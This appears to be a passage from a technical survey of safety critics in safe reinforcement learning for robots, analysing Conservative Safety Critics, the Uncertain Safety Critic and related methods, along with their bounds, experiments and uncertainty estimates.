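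With two state variables and five actions, though, the agent can try nearly everything that matters. On a larger problem, the minimum must include actions missing from the buffer. Suppose the robot is approaching the ledge too fast to stop. In the buffer, both braking and driving on from there end in a fall, but the robot has never swerved at this speed. If the critic guesses that swerving is safe, the minimum is 0 and the state counts as safe. Bootstrapping then spreads this false estimate to every state that leads there. A critic tied to the task policy would make this mistake only if that policy chose to swerve. The best-policy critic searches all actions for the lowest estimate, so it is more exposed to extrapolation error. V-OCBF restricts its target to recorded outcomes for this reason.

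The task policy still determines which states the robot visits. When the robot starts to drive fast along the rim, the correct value of every state stays the same, but the filter now needs values for states that the critic may never have trained on.

If the actions are continuous, such as steering angles, the critic cannot compare all of them. *CrossSafe* (2026), a paper on safety filters for different robot bodies, notes that researchers then use actor-critic algorithms. These train a second policy, the safety policy, to find the safest action, and the critic's target uses that policy's choice instead of the true optimum. While the safety policy is still improving, the critic can lag behind it, just as an ordinary critic lags behind the task policy. A designer can finish training the safety policy before the task policy begins to learn, but the safety policy's evasive manoeuvres will then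 be reliable only in the kinds of situations it was trained on.

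## Deliberate overestimation of risk: Conservative Safety Critics

A designer who can't prevent a critic's mistakes about unfamiliar actions can try to bias those mistakes towards caution. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained a critic to overestimate the probability of failure. Their method, CSC, learns about danger only from a signal that equals 1 when the agent fails and 0 otherwise, so the agent has to fail a few times before the critic is useful. They proved an upper bound on the probability of failure throughout training.

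### Conservative Q-learning with the sign reversed

CSC adapts a method for reward critics. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to stop critics from overrating actions that are missing from a fixed dataset. Their method, conservative Q-learning (CQL), adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}\left[Q(s,a)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[Q(s,a)\right]\right).$$

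D is the dataset or replay buffer, π is the current policy, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The first term lowers the predicted reward of actions the current policy would choose, and the second raises the predicted reward of the recorded actions.

A safety critic's harmful errors are underestimates, so Bharadhwaj and colleagues reverse the sign of the penalty. Their critic minimises

$$\alpha\left(-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}\left[Q_C(s,a)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[Q_C(s,a)\right]\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\left(Q_C(s,a) - y\right)^2\right].$$

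The first term raises the predicted risk of the action the current policy picks in a state drawn from the buffer. The second term lowers the predicted risk of the action the agent actually took in that state. The last term is the ordinary one, which pulls the prediction towards its bootstrapped target y.

This would fix most of the problem in the earlier ledge example, where an operator always reversed the robot one step before the edge and the critic predicted that driving forward from there was safe. The current policy would drive forward there, so the first term raises the predicted risk. No recorded example lowers it, so it rises to 1, the cap that Bharadhwaj and colleagues place on the critic, while the correct value is 0.9. Two steps from the edge, the target is now 0.9 instead of 0, and the correct value is 0.81. At the nine positions where the policy drives forward and the buffer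 also records driving forward, the two penalty terms cancel.

### How much the penalty changes each prediction

For a critic stored as a table, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives the result of one update:

$$Q_C(s,a) = y + \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a\mid s)} - 1\right),$$

where π<sub>β</sub>(a | s) is the share of action a among the recorded actions in state s. Suppose the robot is driving along the rim, and α is 0.5, the value in the CSC experiments.

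| Action | Share in buffer | Share under current policy | Change in predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 50% | 40% | −0.10 |
| Keep speed | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Speed up | 20% | 30% | +0.25 |

The penalty raises the estimated risk of speeding up because the current policy speeds up more often than the policies that filled the buffer. But it also lowers the estimated risk of slowing down, so the critic is conservative only on average. The average change in the estimate is +0.035 over the current policy's choices and exactly zero over those in the buffer.

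Kumar and colleagues, who designed CQL, proved that its first penalty term alone gives a cautious estimate for every action in the recorded states, if α is large enough. Adding the second term makes the estimates less extreme, but then only the average over the policy's actions is guaranteed to be cautious. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes the same pattern for cost critics in industrial control, where CQL overestimates the cost of unfamiliar actions and underestimates the cost of recorded ones.

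Kumar and colleagues needed to evaluate a policy, and an average is enough for that. A safety filter, however, evaluates individual actions and selects those with low predicted risk. In the table, it would select slowing down, whose estimated risk the penalty has just reduced. If braking on a wet stretch of the rim makes the robot skid, the penalty has moved that estimate in the wrong direction.

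Bootstrapping also adds up the changes from later steps. With γ at 0.99, an average increase of 0.01 per step would raise the prediction for a state that is safe forever to 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, the same value as a failure. The average increase in the table is more than three times as large. A lasting difference between the policy and the buffer can therefore push every prediction towards the cap, where the critic no longer separates safe states from unsafe ones.

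### Unseen states and familiar actions

Both penalty terms use states from the buffer, so CSC directly raises the estimated risk of unfamiliar actions only in known states. Kumar and colleagues restricted their penalty to such states because ordinary critic training evaluates unseen actions but never states outside the dataset. That reasoning doesn't apply to a safety filter, which has to estimate the risk of actions in whatever state the robot reaches.

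The penalty still gives some protection, because it raises the critic's risk estimates for actions that lead out of the known states. A robot that has never driven fast near the ledge would first have to approach it at speed, and the critic would probably rate that as risky. But if a new task starts the robot at the rim, or someone pushes it there, the robot is in an unknown state without having taken any of the penalised actions. The critic's output there depends on how the network generalises, and the network may extend the reductions in estimated risk for recorded actions as easily as the increases for unfamiliar ones.

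The second limit is that the penalty is zero when the current policy chooses each action as often as the buffer does, because the ratio in the formula is then 1. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies the average gap in CQL's estimates as the Pearson chi-squared divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, which is zero when they match. The paper also reports that CQL performed worse on two simulated running tasks as the share of random behaviour in the data grew. One possible explanation is that the random actions made the data differ more from the learned policy.

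A critic can easily underestimate the risk of something the robot does often. Suppose each crossing of a mossy corner has a 5% chance of ending in a fall. The robot still has a 36% chance of crossing 20 times without falling. If that happens, the critic may predict a risk of about zero, and the penalty won't raise that prediction if the policy still crosses the corner in the same way.

More recent methods overestimate risk in other ways. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains four cost critics, draws two at random with replacement, and builds each training target from the higher of their predictions. This raises the estimate where the critics disagree, even if the policy matches the data in the buffer. It has no effect where the critics share the same error or when both draws pick the same critic, which happens a quarter of the time.

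### How the agent chooses an action

During training, the CSC agent samples an action from its policy and executes it only if the predicted risk is at or below a threshold ε. Otherwise it samples again, up to 100 times. If no candidate passes, it takes the one with the lowest predicted risk.

The threshold depends on how often the agent has failed recently:

$$\varepsilon = (1-\gamma)\,(\chi - F).$$

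χ is the highest acceptable probability of failure per episode, and F is the average number of failures per episode in the previous round of training. Each failure ends the episode, so F can't exceed 1. With γ at 0.99 and χ at 0.03, the threshold is 0.0003 after a round without failures and 0.0001 if 2% of episodes ended in one. If more than 3% did, the threshold is negative.

These thresholds are very strict. Episodes in the experiments last 500 steps, and the correct value for a fall that is certain to happen 500 steps later is 0.0066, about 22 times the highest possible threshold. The agent probably relies on the least risky candidate much of the time, unless the critic's predictions are negative or almost exactly zero.

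Bharadhwaj and colleagues also describe a practical version in which the agent evaluates all 100 candidates and takes the lowest-risk one among those that pass. The threshold then makes no difference, because the agent takes the lowest-risk candidate whether or not any pass. Choosing the lowest of 100 estimates also favours actions whose risk the critic underestimates, a bias that Gao and colleagues measured in cost critics. If the policy has become nearly deterministic, all 100 candidates are nearly identical, so the agent may have no evasive manoeuvre to choose from.

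The filter also changes what the penalty does. The buffer stores the actions executed after filtering, but the first penalty term samples actions from the unfiltered policy. If the policy proposes speeding up 30% of the time and the filter always blocks it, speeding up never enters the buffer and the penalty pushes its predicted risk towards 1, so a false alarm can reinforce itself. Actions the filter allows become more common in the buffer than under the policy, so the penalty lowers their predicted risk. If one of them is dangerous, only the failures it causes will push its estimate back up.

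### The bound on the probability of failure

CSC uses the critic a second time when it updates the policy. Each update increases expected reward, subject to a limit on predicted failures and a limit δ on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old policy and the new one. Theorem 1 of the paper states that, with high probability, the new policy's probability of failure satisfies

$$V_C^{\text{new}} \le \chi + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_C\sqrt{2\delta}}{(1-\gamma)^2} - \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma} + \zeta.$$

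| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| χ | The acceptable probability of failure that the designer chose |
| γ ε<sub>C</sub> √(2δ)/(1 − γ)² | The most that the change in policy could add |
| Δ/(1 − γ) | The benefit of the critic's deliberate overestimation |
| ζ | The error from estimating the old policy's failure rate from a limited number of samples |

Two of these terms involve the *cost advantage* of an action, which is how much riskier the action is than the old policy's average choice in the same state. Δ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates the cost advantage of the new policy's actions. It has a minus sign because an update that respects the limit according to an inflated estimate leaves some margin below the limit. ε<sub>C</sub>, which is unrelated to the threshold ε, is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute size, that the new policy has in any state.

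Bharadhwaj and colleagues set γ to 0.99 and δ to 0.01. Suppose that ε<sub>C</sub> is 0.1, so that in the worst state the new policy's actions are on average 10 percentage points riskier than the old policy's. The policy-change term is then

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.02}\times 0.99\times 0.1}{(0.01)^2} \approx 140.$$

A probability can't exceed 1, so a bound of 140 gives no information. The overestimation term, Δ/0.01, could cancel it only if Δ, the average overestimate, were 1.4. But if the critic's outputs lie between 0 and 1, the predicted cost advantage is at most 1. The true average advantage is at least −0.1, so Δ can't exceed 1.1.

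The term is large mainly because its denominator is (1 − γ)². With the discount factor of 0.7 that Srinivasan and colleagues used for SQRL, it would be only 0.11, but a fall ten steps away would count for less than 3% of an immediate one. Alternatively, the designer could keep γ at 0.99 and make smaller policy updates. Reducing the term to 0.03 would then require a δ of about 5 × 10<sup>−10</sup>, about 20 million times smaller than in the experiments.

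This part of the bound comes from Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO). Achiam and colleagues noted that updates small enough to satisfy the theory would be too small to be practical, so they used larger ones. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) derives a bound with the same denominator and acknowledges that it loosens as the discount factor approaches 1, unless the policy updates shrink correspondingly. Like CPO, it also leaves out errors in estimating the advantages, the errors that matter most when a learned critic is applied to unfamiliar actions.

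CPO's result also applies to discounted totals, but Bharadhwaj and colleagues interpret V<sub>C</sub> as the probability of failing at any time in an episode. With γ at 0.99, an agent that always fell after 350 steps would have a discounted failure probability just below 0.03, so even a 3% bound on the discounted quantity would allow it to fall in every episode.

### What the appendix says about the bound

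The appendix to the CSC paper derives how large the overestimate must be for the probability of failure to stay below χ. Because the critic's output can't exceed 1, the researchers take 2 as the largest possible ε<sub>C</sub>. Ignoring the sampling error, their condition is

$$\Delta > \frac{2\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma}{1-\gamma} \approx 28$$

at their settings. An overestimate of 28 is impossible for a critic whose output can't exceed 1.

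The penalty's average increase is α times the chi-squared divergence between successive policies, which for small changes is about twice the KL divergence. With the KL divergence at its limit, δ = 0.01, α would have to be above 28/0.02 = 1,400 for the increase to exceed the policy-change term of 28. Conservative Safety Critics uses 0.5. Smaller policy updates would not help, because the increase shrinks in proportion to δ, while the policy-change term shrinks only in proportion to its square root. Dividing δ by 100 would divide the increase by 100 but the policy-change term by only 10.

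Bharadhwaj and colleagues recognise that a much larger α would be impractical. In principle it could make the overestimate as large as the designer likes, but the critic would then reject every action and the agent would never act. They therefore stop after 100 attempts and take the least risky candidate. They concede that this violates the guarantee early in training, when the critic is still inaccurate, but say their experiments show that the guarantee holds for most of training.

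Failure rates below χ in the experiments would not confirm the theorem, because the theorem permits any failure rate at these settings. The same problem affects another result in the paper, that total failures grow only with the square root of the number of steps if χ shrinks over time. Its proof drops the overestimation and policy-change terms together, which is valid only if the overestimate is large enough to cancel the policy change.

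### Five simulated tasks

CSC should therefore be judged mainly by its experiments. Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested it on five simulated tasks:

| Task | Failure |
|---|---|
| Steer a point through a maze with traps | 25 steps in traps |
| Drive a car through a maze with traps | 25 steps in traps |
| Push an upright block with a robot arm | The block topples |
| Push a block within a marked area | The block's centre leaves the area |
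| Walk with a four-legged robot | The robot falls |

Because walking was so difficult, every method started from a controller that could already keep the robot standing. The researchers trained each method on each task with four random seeds. They give χ as 0.03 for the main comparison and 0.05 for the full results in the appendix.

They compared CSC with four other methods. The first was CPO. The second, the base method, maximised reward without any safety constraint, and the third did the same but subtracted 10 from the reward after a failure. The fourth, Q-ensembles, was the most similar to CSC. It also used a safety critic, but instead of the conservative penalty it trained an ensemble of 20 critics to estimate epistemic uncertainty, following an earlier method called Leave No Trace.

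CSC failed significantly less often during training than the other methods, and its reward was comparable or better. Bharadhwaj and colleagues report a failure rate up to 50% lower than that of earlier safe exploration methods. That figure is the best case across the tasks, and they show learning curves but no table of averages. CPO and the ensemble also came close to zero failures eventually, so CSC's main advantage was getting there sooner. This matters on real hardware, where early failures also cause damage.

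The comparison with the ensemble comes closest to testing the penalty itself. The conservative critic did better than one particular ensemble, but the paper doesn't report CSC with α set to zero, so we can't tell how much of the benefit comes from overestimation and how much from the filter and the constrained policy updates. "Conservative Safety Critics" reports nearly the same performance with α at 0.05, 0.5 and 5. If overestimation were the main reason for CSC's success, a hundredfold change in its strength should probably have had some effect. One possible explanation is that the agent often takes the candidate with the lowest estimated risk, and raising every candidate's estimate equally doesn't change which one that is.

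Two further tests used the car. In the first, the researchers put 1,000 transitions into the replay buffer before training and labelled each safe or unsafe by whether the car was in a trap. This reduced failures for every method, most clearly for CSC. In the second, the critic received a penalty for every step in a trap instead of a single signal when the car had used up its 25 steps. CSC again failed less than the other methods. The second test is useful because CPO was designed for such continuous costs, so the rare binary signal in the main experiments may have put it at a disadvantage.

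### Failures at a limit of zero

Lowering χ reduced failures on every task and slowed learning. But the agent still failed quite a few times when χ was zero. Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute this mainly to the critic's errors early in training, which their theorem does not account for precisely. They add that bounding the probability of failure limits the number of failures but does not make it zero. In their experiments, the average number of failures per episode fell quickly after about 500 episodes, or up to 250,000 steps at a maximum of 500 steps per episode.

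Setting the limit χ to zero can achieve little. The threshold ε is then zero when there have been no recent failures and negative otherwise, so any action with positive predicted risk fails the check. The agent therefore takes the candidate with the lowest predicted risk at every step. The filter can't become any stricter, and the agent's safety depends entirely on whether the critic ranks the candidates correctly.

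An untrained critic ranks actions more or less at random. The penalty doesn't help much early in training, because the buffer contains few or no failures and the policy has not yet moved far from the recorded actions. Recovery RL addresses this period more directly by pre-training the critic on staged failures.

### A test against known safe states

The CSC experiments measure the failures of the whole system, not the accuracy of its critic. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) tested this kind of critic on two small control problems whose safe states are known exactly. In one, a particle had to stay within a range on a line. In the other, a simplified car moved at constant speed and could only steer. All critics learned from the same randomly chosen actions and were then evaluated with the best possible safety controller.

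The score was the probability that a critic ranks a randomly chosen unsafe state as riskier than a randomly chosen safe one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. A reachability critic scored close to 1 on both problems. A plain failure-probability critic, like SQRL's, did reasonably well on the particle but not on the car. The critic with the conservative penalty did consistently worse than the plain one, even though the researchers tuned both.

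The comparison favours the reachability critic, which the researchers were proposing and which learned from distances, while the other critics learned only from failures. The comparison between the conservative critic and the plain one doesn't have this problem, because both learned from the same binary signal. The researchers did not test the rest of CSC, and a system that keeps collecting data can correct some of its critic's errors.

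The poor ranking may occur because the penalty's increases to the predicted risk accumulate. The best safety controller acts very differently from a random policy, and in this experiment no new data could close the gap. The penalty therefore adds to the predicted risk at every step of a safe run, but stops accumulating when a run ends in failure. This can bring the predictions for safe states close to those for unsafe ones. A higher threshold would not separate them, because it doesn't change the ranking.

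## When caution stops the agent from working: the Uncertain Safety Critic

An agent can have a perfect safety record because it does nothing useful. In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated car to press buttons among hazards. On CarButton2, the harder version of the task, a car with an ordinary safety critic incurred no safety cost in ten test runs but failed the task in all ten. The researchers designed the Uncertain Safety Critic (USC) to be cautious mainly where it is uncertain or predicts a high safety cost.

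### Why false alarms outlast misses

Suppose the robot can cross a bridge on which it falls 2% of the time. The critic estimates the risk from the crossings so far, and the filter blocks any action with an estimated risk above 5%. The robot has an 18% chance of falling at least once in its first ten crossings. If it does, the estimate rises to at least 10% and the filter blocks the bridge. Since the robot never crosses again, the estimate stays there.

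On a second bridge, the robot falls 20% of the time. It has an 11% chance of completing the first ten crossings without a fall. If it does, the estimated risk is zero, so the filter keeps allowing the bridge. The chance of a fall in the next nine crossings is then 87%. Any such fall lifts the estimate above 5%, so the error is likely to be corrected, but only after the robot falls.

Psychologists call this asymmetry the hot stove effect. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that it doesn't require complete avoidance. In one example, a learner samples an option whose payoffs have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. It takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The final estimate averages −0.14, and about 59% of learners end up with a negative one, because ten new samples dilute a lucky start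 much more than one new sample dilutes an unlucky start. An agent without a filter could develop the same bias if its policy takes risky-looking actions less often. Denrell notes that the bias disappears with enough samples, but an agent can't collect those samples if a filter always blocks the action.

Learning theorists study a similar problem called "apple tasting", where the learner finds out whether an apple is bad only by biting into it. In *Apple Tasting*, Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) consider a learner that classifies items when some rule in a known set is always right. If the learner sees every answer, the lowest achievable expected number of mistakes over T rounds either stays constant or grows in proportion to T. If it sees answers only for the items it accepts, the number can also grow in proportion to √T. So for some problems, a learner that would eventually stop making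 mistakes if it saw every answer will instead make about ten times as many in a hundred times as many rounds. This count treats refusing a good apple and biting a bad one as equally serious, but for the robot a fall is much worse than a detour.

A neural critic may still correct a false alarm about a bridge without new crossings of that bridge, for example because the robot crossed a similar one elsewhere. Whether the correction is right depends on how alike the two bridges are.

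### How inflated estimates hide the safer action

Overestimating risk can do two different kinds of damage. Suppose the robot can brake, turn or drive on, and the filter's threshold is 0.3:

| Action | Correct cost | Raised by 0.3 | Flattened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| Turn | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Drive on | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The filter refuses all three actions when every estimate is raised by 0.3, but the fallback of taking the least risky action still selects braking. An error of 0.03 in the flattened estimates is enough to make turning look safer than braking, and an error of 0.08 can make driving on look safest.

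Flattening also affects how the policy learns. Bethell and colleagues use DDPG and train the policy to increase predicted reward minus λ times predicted cost. The update depends only on how these predictions change with the action, so adding a constant to every cost estimate has no effect. A flat critic, however, doesn't show the policy how to change its actions to reduce cost. The algorithm raises λ after an episode that exceeds the cost budget, but this doesn't help because λ is multiplied by a slope of zero.

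A wrong slope is worse. Suppose that moving towards a button increases predicted reward at a rate of 2, and the critic wrongly adds cost at a rate of 0.5. The car approaches the button when λ is 1, but stays away when λ is 5 because the false cost, multiplied by λ, then outweighs the reward. Under the paper's formula, λ falls after each episode within the budget, so the car should eventually try again. But the filter's threshold is fixed at 0.3, so a car that never goes near the button could remain stuck even after λ has fallen.

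Bethell and colleagues argue that conservative critics flatten their estimates in this way. They compared the critics' cost maps with the true one on CarGoal2, where the car must reach goals among hazards:

| Error (lower is better) | Ordinary critic | Conservative critic | USC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.58 | 1.95 | 0.10 |
| Contrast | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Entropy | 2.50 | 3.02 | 2.16 |

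Gradient error measures how far the map's slopes are from the true slopes. USC's gradient error is 83% lower than the ordinary critic's and 95% lower than the conservative critic's. Entropy error measures whether predicted danger is as concentrated as real danger, and USC does best on this measure too.

The contrast error measures how well a critic separates hazardous regions from safe ones, and the conservative critic did best on it. Bethell and colleagues attribute this to the critic's uniform inflation of cost, but adding the same amount everywhere would leave the contrast unchanged. The large gradient error could come from a flat map or from steep slopes in the wrong places. Scoring a constant map would help to distinguish the two, but the table covers only the three critics. Every method also completed CarGoal2 in all ten test runs, so the comparison doesn't show that poor slopes caused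 the failures on the button tasks.

### Weighting the penalty by uncertainty

USC keeps a conservative penalty but varies its strength from sample to sample. For each recorded state-action pair in a training batch, it computes an uncertainty score

$$u = g^{\top}\left(\sum_{i} g_i\, g_i^{\top} + \delta I\right)^{-1} g,$$

where g is the gradient of the critic's prediction with respect to its parameters, the sum runs over the batch, and δ is a small constant that keeps the matrix invertible. The score is high when the prediction depends on parameters that few other samples help to determine. In a critic stored as a table, a pair that occurs n times in the batch scores about 1/n.

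The penalty's weight is log(1 + u), doubled when the predicted cost is above the batch average. A score of 1 gives a weight of 0.69, or 1.39 when doubled, and a score of 0.1 gives 0.095 before doubling, so a familiar, low-cost sample receives a much smaller penalty than an unfamiliar, high-cost one. The penalty compares the recorded action with alternatives drawn at random from the whole range of actions, whereas the original conservative critic drew them from the current policy.

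Two details of the published formulas are puzzling. The first is the direction of the penalty. As printed, the penalty grows when the alternatives have *higher* predicted costs than the recorded action, so training would lower the estimates for unfamiliar actions. Lower estimates are appropriate for a reward critic, but they make a cost critic optimistic. The accompanying text instead describes a loss that grows when the alternatives look safer, so the sign is probably a misprint. A shorter version that Bethell and colleagues (2026) presented at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents, contains the same formula.

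The score itself is also puzzling. The critic has two hidden layers of 256 units, and so more than 65,000 parameters, while a batch has 64 samples. A network this large can usually adjust each sample's prediction separately. If δ is 10<sup>−6</sup>, as the paper's list of settings suggests, almost every sample would then score close to 1, and the weights would hardly differ except through the doubling. Yet Bethell and colleagues also report that the critic's errors rise almost steadily with its uncertainty, so the score probably carries information, perhaps because the code uses an approximation. They call the score well calibrated on this evidence, but calibration requires more than a steady rise, which shows only that the score ranks predictions by reliability.

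Even if the score works as intended, it is calculated for the recorded action, not separately for each alternative whose cost the penalty is supposed to raise.

### Interpolating across a hazard boundary

A penalty on uncertain regions doesn't make them any less uncertain. Bethell and colleagues recognise that such regions could remain "permanently over-penalised", and they add a refinement step to prevent this. After each update, USC selects the most uncertain samples in the batch and finds the K nearest recorded pairs to each. It then trains the critic towards a weighted average of the neighbours' costs,

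$$\hat{c} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, c_k,$$

with weights inversely proportional to distance. A further term discourages large changes to the critic's earlier predictions.

Interpolation can remove a false alarm far from any hazard without another test, but near the ledge it can hide the danger, as in the earlier example of the pillar between two safe steering angles. Suppose the robot needs half a metre to brake and is 0.45 metres from the edge, so it is certain to fall and the correct target is 1. Of its ten nearest neighbours, one is a fall from 0.40 metres and nine are safe stops from 0.60 metres. The fall is three times as close, so it counts three times as much as each safe stop, and the interpolated target is 3/(3 + 9) = 0.25. This is below the threshold of 0.3, so a critic that learned it would let the robot drive on. Since safe examples usually outnumber failures, interpolation is more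 likely to underestimate danger than to overestimate it.

*Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* describes a related problem in critics that predict how many steps an agent needs to get back to safety. This number is infinite for states from which the agent can't return. Because a neural network's output is continuous, it smooths over the jump from finite to infinite values and rates some unsafe states as safe. USC also relies on a neural network, and its refinement step adds training targets that are themselves smoothed.

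The printed target also seems to mix two quantities. Elsewhere in the paper, c is the cost of a single transition, but the critic predicts the total discounted cost from now on. Suppose the robot is driving toward the ledge and will fall on the fifth step. With the paper's discount factor of 0.95, the correct prediction is 0.95<sup>4</sup>, or about 0.81. Neighbouring samples at the same distance from the edge all have a one-step cost of zero, so the target would be zero. Taken literally, the refinement would remove warnings about future harm where the critic is least certain.

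The results suggest that the code does something else. On all six tasks, the full method had a lower average cost during training than a version without refinement, which would be surprising if its targets ignored future costs. The neighbours' values may be cumulative estimates.

### The reduction of about 40%

Bethell and colleagues say that USC reduces safety violations by about 40%. In the 2026 version, one such figure compares USC with DDPG with no safety mechanism on CarButton1, where USC's cost was nearly 40% lower. The table gives the average cost per episode during training. FetchReach uses a robot arm, and HalfCheetah is a running robot with a speed limit.

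| Task | Budget | No safety mechanism | Ordinary critic | Conservative critic | USC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 1 | 1.05 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 0.96 |
| CarGoal2 | 5 | 5.36 | 5.65 | 5.28 | 5.05 |
| CarButton1 | 5 | 9.50 | 5.96 | 5.57 | 6.01 |
| CarButton2 | 5 | 10.30 | 4.04 | 6.49 | 6.32 |
| FetchReach | 5 | 8.19 | 3.18 | 3.91 | 3.20 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.1 | 21.82 | 0.32 | 2.71 | 0.20 |

On CarButton1, the cost fell 37%, from 9.50 to 6.01, but both other critics did slightly better than USC. USC's cost was 8% higher than the conservative critic's on that task, 3% to 7% lower on the other car tasks and 18% lower on FetchReach. The difference was large only on HalfCheetah, where the conservative critic's cost varied widely. The ordinary critic had a lower cost than USC on three of the six tasks.

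USC's more convincing advantage is that it earned more reward with a similar level of safety violations. On CarButton2, it averaged a reward of 7.69, against 6.45 for the conservative critic and 2.48 for the ordinary one. The ordinary critic's car almost stopped completing this task after about 1,000 training episodes, while USC's car kept succeeding steadily. However, USC needed more computation, and a training run on CarGoal2 took 20 hours instead of 10.

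### Task success and cost after training

For the deployment test, Bethell and colleagues ran each method ten times on the same tasks. Each cell below gives the average cost and the share of runs in which the agent completed the task. The budget is 5 throughout.

| Method | CarGoal2 | CarButton1 | CarButton2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 41.8, 100% | 71.4, 90% | 31.3, 100% |
| CPO | 21.5, 100% | 43.7, 100% | 47.3, 100% |
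| PID Lagrangian | 25.1, 100% | 0.0, 0% | 0.0, 0% |
| Ordinary critic | 31.2, 100% | 0.0, 50% | 0.0, 0% |
| Conservative critic | 27.0, 100% | 7.9, 70% | 14.1, 80% |
| USC without refinement | 26.3, 100% | 22.2, 100% | 24.0, 100% |
| USC | 20.3, 100% | 15.9, 100% | 13.6, 100% |

USC completed all 20 runs on the button tasks, and the conservative critic completed 15. If the two were equally reliable, all five failures would come from the conservative critic only about 2% of the time, so the improvement in success is probably real. However, ten runs can't show how much the improvement would vary if the agents were trained again.

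The results fit the paper's explanation of over-caution less well. The ordinary critic has no penalty that inflates its estimates, yet it failed more often than the conservative critic. PID Lagrangian failed every run on both button tasks. RCPO, another method that weighs reward against cost, completed none of the runs on CarButton1 and three on CarButton2. Adjusting the weight on cost may be enough to make an agent inactive, even without a deliberately pessimistic critic.

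The evidence for USC is weaker on cost than on success. On CarGoal2, every method far exceeded the cost budget of 5. USC's average of 20.3 was 6.7 below the conservative critic's, but the standard error of that difference was about 9.6, given standard deviations across runs of 24.6 and 17.5. On CarButton1, USC's cost was twice the conservative critic's.

On the easier CarGoal1, the whole difference in average cost between USC and the conservative critic comes from one run of each. USC's cost averaged 0.70 with a standard deviation of 2.10, and the conservative critic's averaged 2.00 with a standard deviation of 6.00. With ten runs per method and no negative costs, these figures are possible only if nine of each method's runs had zero cost. USC's other run had a cost of 7, and the conservative critic's had a cost of 20.

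The deployment costs may also be in different units from the budget. The paper assigns a cost of 0.2 to each contact with a hazard, but every average on the four car tasks is a multiple of 0.1, as it would be if each run's cost were a whole number. The rise in USC's average cost on CarGoal2, from 5.05 during training to 20.3 in deployment, also looks odd. If the deployment table counts contacts, 20.3 contacts would cost about 4.1, which would bring USC within the budget, and the conservative critic's 27 would cost 5.4. The ranking of the methods would not change.

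### Getting evidence about refused actions

Interpolation reuses data the agent already has, so it can't show whether a refused action is safe. McCarthy and colleagues' optimistic exploration gets this evidence by trying doubtful actions, which is dangerous on a real machine. A simulator allows the same tests without damage. In *C-MCTS*, Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues (2023) train their critic in a detailed simulator while varying the weight on cost, so that the data include both cautious and reckless behaviour near the boundary. During deployment, a planner uses the critic to discard unsafe branches while searching possible futures.

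In a simulated rock-sampling task, the planner operated closer to the cost limit than an earlier planning method, but earned more reward and had fewer violations. These results depend on the simulator being accurate. When Parthasarathy and colleagues made the simulated sensor more reliable than the real one, the critic learned to rely too heavily on the sensor's readings and the agent violated the limit.

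They also tried ignoring the critic when its predictions were too uncertain. Their planner uses an ensemble and disregards a warning if the standard deviation of the members' predictions exceeds a set limit. With the limit at 0.1, the planner disregarded most warnings and exceeded the cost budget. With the limit at 0.5, it disregarded only the warnings on which the members disagreed most, and it stayed within the budget.

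## Ensembles, dropout and evidential critics compared on robots: SEVI

Parthasarathy and colleagues' planner ignored warnings that were too uncertain, but many safety filters reject an action when its estimated risk is too uncertain. Either rule works only if the uncertainty estimate is high where the critic is wrong. In *SEVI*, a preprint from October 2026, Shithil and Liu compared uncertainty estimates from ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and evidential regression on simulated and real robot arms.

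### Where each estimate comes from

An ensemble consists of several critics trained separately from different random initial weights. The average of their outputs is the risk estimate, and the standard deviation measures epistemic uncertainty. Suppose five critics output risks of 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12 for crossing a damp patch, and 0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.13 and 0.30 for entering a mossy corner. Both sets average 0.10, but the standard deviation is 0.016 for the patch and 0.12 for the corner.

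A Bayesian neural network would weight every possible setting of its parameters by how well it fits the data, then measure how much the resulting predictions differ. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed Monte Carlo dropout in 2016 as an approximation that needs little computation. Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units during training. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this after training, runs the network several times on the same input, and uses the spread of the outputs as the uncertainty.

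That spread depends partly on the dropout rate, which the designer chooses. Suppose a prediction of 0.5 is the sum of 100 equal contributions, and each run drops each contribution with probability 0.1 and scales up the rest. The standard deviation is then 0.017, whether the network learned from a hundred examples or a million. In a real network, training can change how the prediction is divided among the contributions, so the data has some influence on the spread, but the spread need not shrink to zero as more data is added.

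Evidential regression needs only one network and one run. Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, treat each training target as a draw from a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance. The network outputs four numbers that describe what it has learned about that distribution: m, ν, α and β. The best guess for the mean is m, and ν acts like the number of observations behind that guess. The other two describe the noise. The two kinds of uncertainty are

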